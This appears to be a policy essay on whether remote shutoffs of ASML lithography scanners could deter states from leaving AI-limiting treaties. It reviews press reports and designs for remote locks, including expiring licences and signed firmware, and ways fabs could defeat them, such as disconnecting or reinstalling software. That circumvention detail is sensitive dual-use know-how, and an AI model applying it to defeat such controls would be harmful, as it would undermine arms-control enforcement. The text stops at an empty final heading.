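# Remote disablement of chipmaking lithography machines as a deterrent to leaving an AI agreement

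## Scanners, AI agreements and the problem of breakout

Lithography scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and no factory can make modern computer chips without them. The Dutch company ASML makes most of the advanced ones and can reportedly disable some of them remotely. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the development of artificial intelligence, mostly by controlling the specialised chips on which AI runs. A state could leave such an agreement and use the chip factories on its soil to make AI chips. If the manufacturer could disable the scanners in those factories, the state might decide to stay in the agreement, or it might leave anyway and find a way to keep the scanners running.

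### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds a chip in dozens of layers. For each patterned layer, the wafer is first coated with a light-sensitive film. The scanner then directs light onto a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image to a quarter size and project it onto a patch of the wafer no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres. The mask and wafer slide in opposite directions while a narrow band of light sweeps across the patch (hence "scanner"), and then the wafer moves to the next patch. Other machines develop the film and etch the pattern into the material below, and the wafer returns for its next layer. Each layer must align with the one beneath it to within a few nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. Engineers call this accuracy overlay.

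A simple formula gives the finest lines that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance between the centers of adjacent lines. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics take in, and k₁ is a factor that a fab can lower through better technique. For a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25.

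Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use laser light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres in the better machines. Immersion scanners put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA from about 0.93 to 1.35. The formula then gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometres, and in practice fabs reach 38. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, which is much of why the machines are so hard to build. With an NA of 0.33, they print lines with a half-pitch of about 13 nanometres in one exposure.

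A country without EUV can still make serious AI chips by multi-patterning, in which the fab prints a single layer in several exposures. One example is the "7-nanometre" generation of chips, whose name is a trade label and doesn't match any measurement on the chip. In the version from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips to other firms' designs, the closest wires repeat every 40 nanometres, a half-pitch of 20. An immersion scanner cannot print lines that close together in one exposure, but it can print them 80 nanometres apart. After etching those lines, the fab can coat the wafer again and print a second set in the gaps. In a variant of this method, the fab starts with one set of lines, grows a thin film on the side walls of each, and strips the original lines away, leaving two lines of film for each original. Doing this twice gives four lines for each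 original. Further exposures then cut the lines to length.

TSMC brought its first 7-nanometre process into volume production in 2018 with immersion DUV alone, and Nvidia's A100, the leading AI training chip of 2020, was made on a process from that family. Each additional exposure in multi-patterning takes scanner time and adds a chance of error, so the fab gets fewer good chips from the same machines. Multi-patterning also tolerates less overlay error. A scanner whose overlay has drifted by a few nanometres may still print older kinds of chip well but spoil multi-patterned ones.

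ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. Its one real competitor in immersion DUV is Nikon of Japan, while Canon, also Japanese, sells simpler DUV machines. Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have both DUV and EUV scanners in their fabs. China has a large stock of DUV scanners, including immersion machines, but, according to ASML, no EUV scanners. Beijing has spent heavily to end its dependence on foreign toolmakers (tens of billions of dollars, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*), with uneven results. China is therefore the most difficult case for an AI agreement, because it has many foreign-built immersion scanners and long practice in reducing its reliance on foreign suppliers.

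### Why draft agreements put inspectors in fabs

The argument for watching fabs is that only a few of them matter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They point out that TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) had already argued for following chips from the factory rather than hunting for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers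 are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

Several plans build on this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is both a scenario and a recommendation, has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the scheme would have both countries send auditors into the few factories that can make AI chips, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of the agreement would withhold the most advanced chips from other states. The paper lists EUV machines among the chokepoints that export controls already cover.

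In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) grade measures of this kind by how ready the technology is. They give the top grade to spotting the construction of a new fab. Verifiably shutting down an existing fab also gets the top grade, because satellite images and electricity use would show whether it was running. Inspections inside fabs and control over equipment such as EUV machines get the middle grade. They also sketch a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips. They think rivals could easily verify each other's compliance because fabs are so large, costly and fragile.

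Inspectors and cameras let the other parties see what a fab is making but give them no power over it. A government that has decided to leave openly can send the inspectors home and keep the scanners. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching covert violations "do not prevent overt violations". For those they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force, but export controls do nothing about a scanner installed years ago.

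*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, has the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about controlling the supply of new chips because the world has so few fabs and toolmakers that, in the worst case, the parties could halt production. But they assess only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty. If a fab is in the country that has just left the agreement, someone outside that country would have to halt its production.

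### What the drafts provide for a state that leaves

Scher and colleagues worry especially about a state that joins an agreement, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws, because AI chips go out of date within a few years but a fab can go on making new ones for many. Under their draft agreement, members could transfer chipmaking equipment, even to each other, only if the United States and China both consented after weighing the risk that the recipient might leave. The two countries could also cap the yearly output of AI chips so that no state has a large surplus of capacity when it withdraws.

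Under Article XV of the draft, a state may leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in jeopardy, and it must give twelve months' notice. During those months it must either send its larger clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into approved hands, or make them permanently inoperable under supervision. The draft elsewhere counts lithography tools as chipmaking equipment, so the rule seems to cover scanners. But the withdrawing state would have to disable its own scanners, or let others in to do it, when it has least reason to cooperate. If it refuses, the remaining parties may take Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes, though they are supposed to try milder pressure such as sanctions first.

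Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, so that members worried that a country outside the agreement might suddenly catch up could leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre. But such a short period also leaves the other members little time to do anything about the departing member's fabs. Finke assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that the parties have no means of halting one another's AI development, which makes reputation the main reason to comply.

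The best-known precedent is North Korea, which left the NPT and went on to build nuclear weapons. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, as Finke notes, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but neither stopped the programme.

Scher and colleagues mention some stronger measures that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, or every new AI chip could carry a hardware lock that needs continuing approval from several governments. If a state withdrew, the others could withhold approval and its chips would stop working. These measures would disable chips that a state already has, but they would not prevent it from making new chips without locks in fabs that still work. Disabling the scanners is worth considering because it would target that production.

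Hardly anyone seems to have proposed disabling lithography machines remotely as part of an AI agreement. The treaty and verification papers of 2025 and 2026 appear to contain no such proposal. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches, but as controls on AI chips. Their categories for fabs are inspections, output caps and export controls on equipment.

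The closest idea to remote disablement appears in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which proposes attaching a tamper-resistant security processor to every important AI chip. It suggests that manufacturing equipment in the fabs that make these processors could "potentially be locked to produce only that design", and that each machine would need authorisation from an international body to make anything else. The lock is meant to prevent anyone from introducing tampered processors into the supply, but a lock under international control might in principle also deter a country from withdrawing from an AI agreement.

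### Breakout, denial and punishment

Arms controllers call a dash for a forbidden capability a breakout. Scher and colleagues use the word for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can step in. A narrower sense is more useful for scanners: a state leaves or breaks an agreement and then races to make what the agreement limited, in this case AI chips. How long the race takes depends heavily on what the state has to begin with. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, Scher and colleagues estimate, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough to be dangerous. They chose to leave both standing, for the sake of the benefits, and accepted a shorter breakout time as the cost. (Disabling scanners would, of course, leave every AI chip that a state already owns in working order.)

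A few months can matter a good deal. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rivals who pause AI development, each of whom will keep to the pause only while it could still respond to a secret advance by the other. At the start, the weaker side is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so by month 24 catching up would take only 5.74 months. Under the example's assumptions, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan considers secret cheating rather than open withdrawal. But the catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows, so if disabled scanners slowed that growth in a country that had left an agreement, the others would have more time to respond.

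Deterrence means persuading a government beforehand that leaving an agreement is not worth it. The political scientist Glenn Snyder, writing about nuclear strategy in the late 1950s, distinguished two ways to do this. Under deterrence by denial, the government expects its breakout attempt to fail. Under deterrence by punishment, it expects that the attempt might succeed but that the consequences would outweigh the gains. Scher and colleagues appeal to denial when they ask states to gather their AI chips in a few known places. Other states could then disable the chips quickly, and that prospect should discourage an attempt. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, describes a harsher arrangement, in which either side can deny the other its computing power by destroying it, but only by accepting the very heavy loss of its own.

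Disabling scanners could deter withdrawal through both denial and punishment. It would deny the withdrawing state some of its AI chips, and it would punish the state by hurting its whole economy, because the same scanners also print chips for phones, cars and washing machines. Punishment seems the weaker deterrent here. A government that expects advanced AI to settle its place in the world may accept severe economic damage, as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. Denial works only if the scanners stay off, even though the withdrawing state has them in its own buildings, employs people who know them well and can take them apart. If its engineers had them printing again within weeks, the shutdown would be expensive but would barely delay the state. If they needed years, the other states might have time to act, or a dash for advanced AI might no longer be worth making. Can a vendor's control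 over the machines, through its locks, updates, parts and engineers, stop a withdrawing state from making AI chips, or only slow it down?

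## What vendors are reported to be able to do

Most of what the public knows about a remote shutoff for scanners comes from one Bloomberg story, published in May 2024 and carried in full by the South African site TechCentral. The story was about a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, not an AI agreement, and its information about the shutoff came from anonymous sources.

### The May 2024 report

Two of these people told Bloomberg that American officials had privately raised with Dutch and Taiwanese officials the question of what would happen if China attacked Taiwan. Two others said that ASML had reassured the Dutch government, at a meeting about the threat, that it could disable the machines remotely. The Netherlands had also run simulations of an invasion to judge the risks.

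Bloomberg's story has very little on how the shutoff would work. Its sources said that EUV scanners need regular servicing and updates, and that as part of this ASML can remotely force a shutoff, which would act as a kill switch. Other outlets describe three different designs, any of which could fit Bloomberg's wording. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) describes ASML triggering the shutdown through a software update. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines if China invades Taiwan* (2024) describes a shutdown through the same channel ASML uses for servicing and updates. Data Center Dynamics' *ASML adds remote kill switch to TSMC's EUV machines* describes a switch that ASML is believed to have added during routine servicing.

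Nobody in a position to confirm the story did so. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the White House National Security Council and the US defence and commerce departments did not answer. When The Register, a British technology site, asked ASML about a kill switch, the company again declined to comment, but confirmed that its equipment, like most machinery in a chip plant, needs a lot of maintenance to keep running. TNW found a statement on ASML's website that the company's embedded software "steers and controls" all its lithography systems, and guessed that a kill switch might be somewhere in the millions of lines of code. Software that runs a machine can presumably stop it, but that doesn't mean someone outside the fab can make it do so.

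Bloomberg had two sources for the central claim, along with details such as the meeting and the simulations, so ASML probably did give the assurance. But the assurance is a company's description of its own product, reported secondhand, and Bloomberg's sources did not describe a test or a demonstration. ASML also had a reason to calm the officials, since the Dutch government was already restricting its exports at American request.

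The many later articles add no independent support because they retell Bloomberg's story, sometimes with changes. According to Heise's *In case China invades Taiwan*, ASML gave its assurance to the American government. Data Center Dynamics attributes the invasion simulations to ASML instead of the Netherlands. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* limits the shutoff to High-NA EUV machines, a newer and more expensive type with a larger numerical aperture, while Bloomberg applied it to EUV machines in general. NL Times adds that TSMC gave the same assurances as ASML. Bloomberg's opening sentence credits both companies with ways to disable the machines, but the story gives no details of TSMC's.

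A remote shutoff would be easier during an invasion of Taiwan than when a state withdraws from an AI agreement. If China invaded, TSMC would presumably want its scanners to stop, and its staff could help stop them. They would also have good reason to keep the machines connected to ASML until the last moment. In a withdrawing state, the fab's owner and the government both want the scanners to keep printing. The government also chooses when to withdraw, so it could have its fabs disconnect their machines the week before it gave notice. ASML may therefore be able to disable machines in Taiwan, as it told the Dutch government, and still be unable to disable those of an unwilling customer.

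### Liu's "non-operable" fab

Bloomberg ended its story with a remark by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, which it took as a hint that an invader would find the company's machines out of order. Bloomberg dated the interview to September, but it aired on 31 July 2022, according to the transcript from CNN (2022). Bloomberg also left out Liu's reasons. He said that taking TSMC by force would make its factory "non-operable" because such a sophisticated plant depends on the outside world in real time. He gave the examples of materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis from Europe, Japan and the United States, and did not mention a switch for disabling the machines remotely.

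On Liu's account, a fab would run down without anyone sending a command, as suppliers stopped delivering, foreign engineers stopped answering calls, stocks ran out and faults piled up. That could take a while, and it would affect every kind of machine in the fab. A vendor's remote switch would work at once and could disable only the scanners, but someone would have to decide to use it. A clever engineer might get around a software lock, but would still need replacement parts if suppliers stayed away. A fab could prepare for a supply cut-off by stockpiling parts and chemicals, though this would not help against a lock. Liu's mechanism also depends on many suppliers in several countries withholding support, while a switch requires only the company that built the machine.

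Liu's remark is therefore evidence of what withdrawing service might do, but hardly any evidence for remote disablement. He was also arguing against an invasion. Fareed Zakaria had just asked him whether TSMC's importance might tempt Beijing to seize it, and as TSMC's chairman, Liu had an obvious interest in answering that there would be nothing left worth seizing.

### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

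ASML has said more about tracking its machines, because it had to defend itself. On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised a concern in a series of meetings with senior ASML executives that an EUV machine might have reached China, in breach of export controls. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports that unnamed senior officials also told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including systems for transporting the machines. The officials declined to show any evidence, saying it was too sensitive.

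ASML denied the entire allegation. In July, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reported that people briefed on the allegation described it as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some thought that related components might have, perhaps through ASML's suppliers. No supporting evidence was public by 29 July, when Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) reviewed the affair in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*. They add that having a scanner would not give a Chinese firm the maintenance capabilities needed to run it at a competitive level.

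ASML's quoted statements are narrower than the press's account of its position. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri for Reuters, quotes an emailed statement that begins "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China" and goes on to deny shipping any component, module or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". Both denials cover only what ASML itself shipped, so they do not rule out a machine resold by a customer or a part sent by a supplier. They also do not rule out shipments of parts that EUV and DUV machines have in common. The company's direct quotations in Tom's Hardware are about false rumours and compliance with the law, not monitoring.

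The stronger claims are available only in paraphrase. The Economist reports that ASML told American officials it had built 340 EUV machines, had since retired 26 of them, and knew exactly where each one was, with none in China. It also reports that only ASML can transport the machines, that the company monitors them online, and that its engineers handle the components it ships to customers' fabs. Tom's Hardware summarises Bloomberg's description of an internal ASML presentation, which counts 314 machines in operation and 26 retired, the same total. According to this summary, EUV scanners communicate continuously with ASML, so the company can detect interruptions, abnormal activity and connection problems, and customers cannot take a scanner apart, move it and reinstall it without ASML's direct assistance. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) argues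 more simply that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so it is close to impossible to move one, let alone run it, without ASML knowing.

These accounts agree, but they all seem to go back to what ASML told officials or wrote for its own use, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ASML was also defending itself against a serious charge when it made these claims. Still, it would be taking a considerable risk if it gave the American government an exact count and a location for every machine without knowing them.

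If the paraphrases are right, ASML has a standing data connection to every working EUV scanner. That makes the 2024 report more plausible, because a remote command could travel over the connection. But ASML described the connection as a way to monitor scanners, and a link that sends data out of a fab may not accept commands. If a withdrawing state disconnected its scanners, ASML would soon detect the interruption, but detecting it would not prevent it. Neither The Economist nor Tom's Hardware addresses whether disconnected scanners would keep printing, which is the most important question for a switch meant to work against an unwilling owner.

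The monitoring could be useful to an AI agreement even without a switch. Scanners going silent all over a country would warn the other members that something was afoot, perhaps before any chips came out. (The 26 retired machines presumably send no data at all, so ASML must keep track of those in some other way.)

The Dutch government has added little. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told The Economist on 2 July that the government was not then investigating the American allegation. Eight days later, in written answers to parliament, he wrote that there was then no cause for enforcement action (Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*). He declined to assess ASML's statements because the cabinet does not discuss individual companies in public. A government with that policy would probably neither confirm nor deny a remote shutoff, so the trade ministry's refusal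 to comment in 2024 is weak evidence either way.

### Customers who service their own machines

According to Bloomberg's 2024 story, ASML offers certain customers joint service contracts, under which they do some of the routine maintenance on their scanners themselves. These contracts let clients such as TSMC access their own machines' systems. Liu told CNN that TSMC's engineers had used augmented-reality lenses during the pandemic to work with engineers in the Netherlands and California, so at least some of this cooperation can happen without a foreign expert on site.

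Joint maintenance contracts weaken a vendor's hold on the machine, though it is hard to tell by how much. A fab with such a contract employs people who have worked on the scanner and have some authorised access to its systems. That access would be of modest help against a lock if it only lets them read error messages and run standard checks, but if it lets them reinstall or change the control software, they might be able to remove the lock, or at least find it. Bloomberg does not describe the level of access. Customers with these contracts still depend on ASML because, according to the same story, EUV machines quickly break down without its spare parts. But members of an agreement who wanted a dependable switch would probably have to examine these contracts closely, and fabs would be reluctant to give up the right to do their own maintenance.

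Bloomberg also reports that ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data. If that data includes chip designs and process settings, as one would expect, ASML may be able to see that a scanner is running but not what it is printing. In that case, ASML could shut down a scanner remotely, but it could not on its own block production of AI chips while allowing production of chips for cars.

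### DUV scanners and other makers

Bloomberg's sources said the remote shutoff applied to EUV machines, and the story mentions ASML's older scanners only in discussing export controls. ASML's 2026 claims about locations and continuous communication also concern EUV machines. ASML says China has no EUV scanners, but The Economist counts hundreds of ASML's DUV machines there. Some American experts believe these could make millions of advanced chips with multi-patterning. The reported shutoff would therefore matter most if the United States, South Korea or Taiwan withdrew from the agreement, and it would not affect the machines that a Chinese breakout would depend on.

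There is some reason to think ASML could do something similar to a DUV scanner. ASML says its software controls all its lithography systems. It also seems to provide software support for the DUV machines in China, since the MATCH Act, an American bill introduced in April 2026, would restrict that support along with servicing and spare parts. A company that writes and updates a machine's software could in principle send an update that stops the machine. But this is an inference from how ASML does business. It doesn't show that ASML has built such a function, that Chinese fabs keep their scanners connected to the company, or that they would install an update without checking it first.

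None of this evidence is about Nikon or Canon either. Nikon's immersion scanners can also do multi-patterning, so if a shutdown covered only ASML's machines, a fab could keep using any Nikon scanners it had.

Confirmed by the company or person concerned:

- ASML's embedded software controls all its lithography systems, and its equipment needs heavy maintenance.
- ASML denies having shipped any EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China.
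- Liu said that a TSMC fab taken by force would stop working for want of outside supplies and support.

Reported by unnamed people or in paraphrase:

- ASML told the Dutch government that it can shut off EUV scanners remotely.
- ASML monitors its EUV scanners online, knows where all 340 are, and has to be involved when one moves.
- Some customers do part of the maintenance and have access to their machines' systems.

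Unknown, going by these reports:

- how the shutoff works, and whether ASML has ever tried it on a scanner in a customer's fab
- whether an EUV scanner keeps printing after its owner disconnects it
- whether the owner could undo a shutdown, with or without the access that a joint service contract gives
- whether ASML can shut off its DUV scanners, and whether Nikon or Canon can shut off theirs

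## How a remote lock on a scanner could work

ASML has not explained how its reported shutoff works, but there are only a few ways to stop a machine through its software. The vendor could send a command over a network, install an update that disables the scanner, issue licences that expire, or withhold updates and the keys that unlock features. A withdrawing state can have its fabs cut their outside connections before it gives notice, which would affect the four designs very differently. Public documents describe some of what each design would need on a scanner, and the rest is inferred from other equipment, mostly from proposals for locking AI chips.

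### The link between fab and vendor

Around 2001 International Sematech, a chipmakers' consortium, was promoting "e-diagnostics". Semiconductor Digest's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics* defines this as a supplier's authorised staff accessing a machine over a network from outside the factory. Chipmakers were wary. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Who is doing what with supplier-to-fab e-diagnostics*, ST, a European company, fitted its tools with boxes that could eventually have given suppliers remote access, but was not ready to allow it. Electronics360 reports that before the pandemic ASML's customers were still reluctant to allow even a camera into their fabs, for fear of losing trade secrets.

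Remote access to the machines is now routine. Gerhardt's *A World-Wide-Secure-Web* (2025), slides by an ASML systems engineer, describes secureWISE, a product that ASML has used since 2005 and that supports all its equipment. That presumably includes DUV scanners, though the slides don't show which fabs have the link switched on, in China or anywhere else. Gerhardt lists four uses for it: downloading data files, monitoring performance automatically, viewing the operator's screen (and taking control of it only if the operator approves), and sending "authorized commands to equipment".

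All this traffic passes through a server in the fab. According to an article in 3DInCites, republished by the company that sells secureWISE, every toolmaker connects through this server, which confirms who is connecting, limits what they may do and keeps a log. The fab can therefore block the traffic there. Fabs are also learning more about the computers inside their tools. A standard that the industry body SEMI published in October 2024 covers how suppliers report the operating system and version on each computer they connect to the factory network. It is a security measure, but it would also give a fab a list of computers to check for a lock.

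### A shutdown command

To stop a scanner by command, ASML would send a message over this link to the fab's server, which would pass it to the scanner's control software. Gerhardt's slides document a channel for commands, but not which commands it can carry or who authorises them. A channel that can carry an instruction to run a diagnostic test may not support one to stop the scanner permanently.

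A fab's own computers, at least, can stop ASML's machines. ASML's *Price Quotation* (2019) offers a refurbished stepper to Akoustis, an American maker of radio filters. A stepper is a simpler relative of the scanner and exposes each patch of the wafer in one flash. The offer includes an interface through which the fab's host computer can block further processing and carry out other remote control functions. ASML's own link may or may not give access to the same functions.

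A command that only stopped the scanner would achieve little, because the operators could restart it. The command would have to make a lasting change, perhaps by erasing a file the scanner needs at start-up or setting a flag that only ASML can clear. ASML would also need a live connection and valid credentials on the fab's server, and the fab can end the connection by unplugging a cable.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) rejects a simple "off" signal for AI chips because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is shielded and offline. Scanners are much harder to hide than chips, but knowing where a scanner is doesn't help anyone get a signal to it. The other members of an agreement would have to send the signal while the scanners were still connected, probably before they were sure that a state was leaving. ASML's monitoring wouldn't solve this, because by the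 time the company noticed a lost connection, the signal could no longer get through.

### An update that disables the scanner

An update could also disable the scanner, with less dependence on timing, and TNW understood the reported shutoff to work this way. ASML would supply a software package over the link or on a storage device that an engineer brings to the fab. According to 3DInCites, the fab's server checks updates for viruses before passing them to equipment. That check would probably not flag a genuine ASML release with one extra condition in it. Under the terms of the Price Quotation, ASML installs the software itself.

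Once installed, the new software could stop the scanner immediately or on a set date. It could also shift exposures by a few nanometres, which would ruin multi-patterned layers while the machine appeared to work normally. A fab constantly measures overlay on its wafers, so it would soon notice the errors, though finding their cause might take longer. ASML has the access to install such software, but there is no public evidence that it has ever done so.

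If the fab cuts its connection and sends the vendor's engineers away, ASML can't install new updates. An update already on the machine keeps working, so ASML would have to plant it in advance on the scanners of customers who had done nothing wrong, and hope that none of those customers found it. A careful fab could still decline updates or try them on one scanner first. The Price Quotation also lets the customer keep backup copies of the software, and a fab with a clean copy could reinstall it unless the machine blocks older versions.

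### An expiring licence

A scanner with an expiring licence stops working unless the vendor keeps renewing it. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep pressed. A fab can defeat a shutdown command by disconnecting from the vendor, but with an expiring licence, disconnecting triggers the lock because the fab can't receive the next licence.

Researchers have worked out the details for AI chips under the name offline licensing. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary password that is good for a set amount of work, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives the steps:

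1. A regulator writes a small file that contains the chip's identity number, an allowance of use and a serial number for the licence. The regulator signs the file with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
2. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. It also checks that the file is for this chip and that the serial number is higher than any it has already used.
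3. The chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about eight days for a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second. On a scanner, the meter could count wafers or days. Suppose a licence covers 150,000 wafer exposures and the scanner makes 5,000 a day. The licence would normally last 30 days, but a withdrawing state could save the remaining exposures for AI chips. A limit in days would prevent this, but it requires a clock that the fab cannot turn back.

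The state can also choose when to leave, and a sensible government would withdraw just after a licence renewal. If each licence lasts L days and the fab has saved S days' worth of unused licences, the scanner could then run for another L + S days, so the other members should plan on that. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the fab, so with 30-day licences and none saved, the state could finish some of the AI chips already in progress but none that it started after leaving.

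Stopping fabs from saving up licences is therefore important. For the firmware design, Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving proof that the chip has used its old ones. The later off-switch design is stricter. The chip generates a new random number with each licence request, and the licence issued in response works only for that number.

None of this requires a permanent connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for licences that arrive on physical media, and Petrie thinks the owners of offline chips could apply for licences by email. A chipmaker worried about its secrets could keep its scanners offline all year and have someone carry request codes out and licences in.

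Whoever issues the licences must control the signing key and ensure that the fab cannot alter the check. There is no public evidence of an expiring licence on any ASML scanner. The closest reference in the Price Quotation is to "time-based usage" of computational lithography products, which are programs for calculating mask patterns. According to TechSpot, ASML circulated a presentation about its EUV scanners in Washington in 2026 to convince officials that none were running in China. A scanner that stopped by itself after losing contact would have strongly supported that case, but the published accounts mention only detection. This is weak evidence that the EUV scanners have no such lock, though ASML may have had reasons to keep one secret.

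### Withheld updates and feature keys

ASML could also stop issuing software. The Price Quotation describes software keys that enable features on the older stepper. The focus calibration program needs a "Software Configuration Key", which the customer orders for each machine. Another key, used with a special wafer table, raises the stepper's maximum wafer thickness from 600 to 1,000 micrometres. Customers also download software tools from a portal that ASML runs.

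The vendor can withhold these things without access to the scanner, because it controls the keys and downloads. Disconnecting the scanner therefore wouldn't prevent it. But the withholding would make no difference for a while, since nothing in the Price Quotation suggests that an installed key lapses, and the scanner would keep the functions it has. The fab would lose software fixes and access to any features it hasn't yet bought. It might also be unable to restore a function after replacing a computer, if the key works only with the original hardware, as licence keys for other machines often do. These losses would add up slowly and do the most harm if the fab were also short of parts and calibration.

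### Making the lock hard to remove

The expiring licence is the only one of the four designs that both works on a disconnected scanner and stops it within a predictable time. It works only if the fab's engineers cannot remove it, and owners of other locked machines have often removed the locks.

The obvious attack is to replace the software that contains the lock. The usual defence is signed firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs a device, and each time the device starts, it refuses to run any firmware without the manufacturer's signature. To block old versions from before the lock existed, the device also has a counter that can only go up, often a row of tiny fuses that it can blow but not restore. It rejects any firmware with a version number below the counter. Petrie notes that if the manufacturer ever signs a release with a security hole, a device whose counter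 still permits that release stays open to attack indefinitely.

The lock also has to be protected against tampering. With public-key signatures, the scanner contains no secret worth stealing, but the fab must not be able to replace the vendor's public key with its own. Petrie's off-switch design builds the key permanently into the circuit. The meter and the record of used licences need protection too, or a fab could copy the memory just after loading a licence and restore that copy whenever the licence ran out. A fab could also tamper with the clock. For chips, Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

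A single check gives an attacker only one target, however well protected it is, so the off-switch design uses thousands of checks. Each is a block of fewer than 40,000 transistors that performs a small but necessary part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

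A scanner could have a rougher version of this. ASML says that software coordinates the mechanical and electronic modules inside its scanners. The company could presumably put separate checks in the controllers for the wafer stage, the laser and the alignment sensors, so that an engineer who replaced one computer would still have to get past the checks in the others.

But much of the chip designs' security comes from the large number of chips an attacker would have to unlock, and there are far fewer scanners. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that takes a specialist a week per chip is hardly worth making. China has only hundreds of ASML DUV machines, so a government could assign a team of engineers to each one. Scanner controllers also probably include ordinary circuit boards, which engineers can probe and replace, whereas the features of an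 advanced chip are too small for most circuit-editing tools. Petrie mainly considers the threat from a secret private project with a billion dollars, and treats a state openly trying to unlock hardware in its possession as the "ambitious" case. A state that withdrew from the agreement would normally be in that position with its scanners.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that locks built into hardware are among the least mature. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, so that inspectors can see any interference, rather than tamper-proof. This makes sense for catching secret cheating while an agreement is in force, but it offers little against a government that has left openly and no longer needs to hide its tampering. A scanner lock would therefore have to resist attack, though perhaps only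 for the months or years that the other members needed.

Coded locks on nuclear weapons, called permissive action links, are the best-known attempt to keep control of a machine that might fall into the wrong hands. They prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. The earliest were little more than locks on the control and firing systems. Later ones encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, so bypassing the lock doesn't yield a working weapon. Some also wreck the weapon if someone tampers with it.

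A scanner lock could use encryption, as a nuclear weapon's lock does. The stepper in the Price Quotation can save its calibration settings, and a vendor could encrypt such data and supply the key with each licence. But a nuclear weapon stays locked almost all its life, and a thief would have to work fast, whereas a scanner runs day and night with its data decrypted. Engineers could try to copy the settings before their government withdrew from the agreement, and they could work undisturbed afterwards. Few fabs would accept a lock that might destroy the scanner because of a false alarm.

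### Stolen keys and accidental shutdowns

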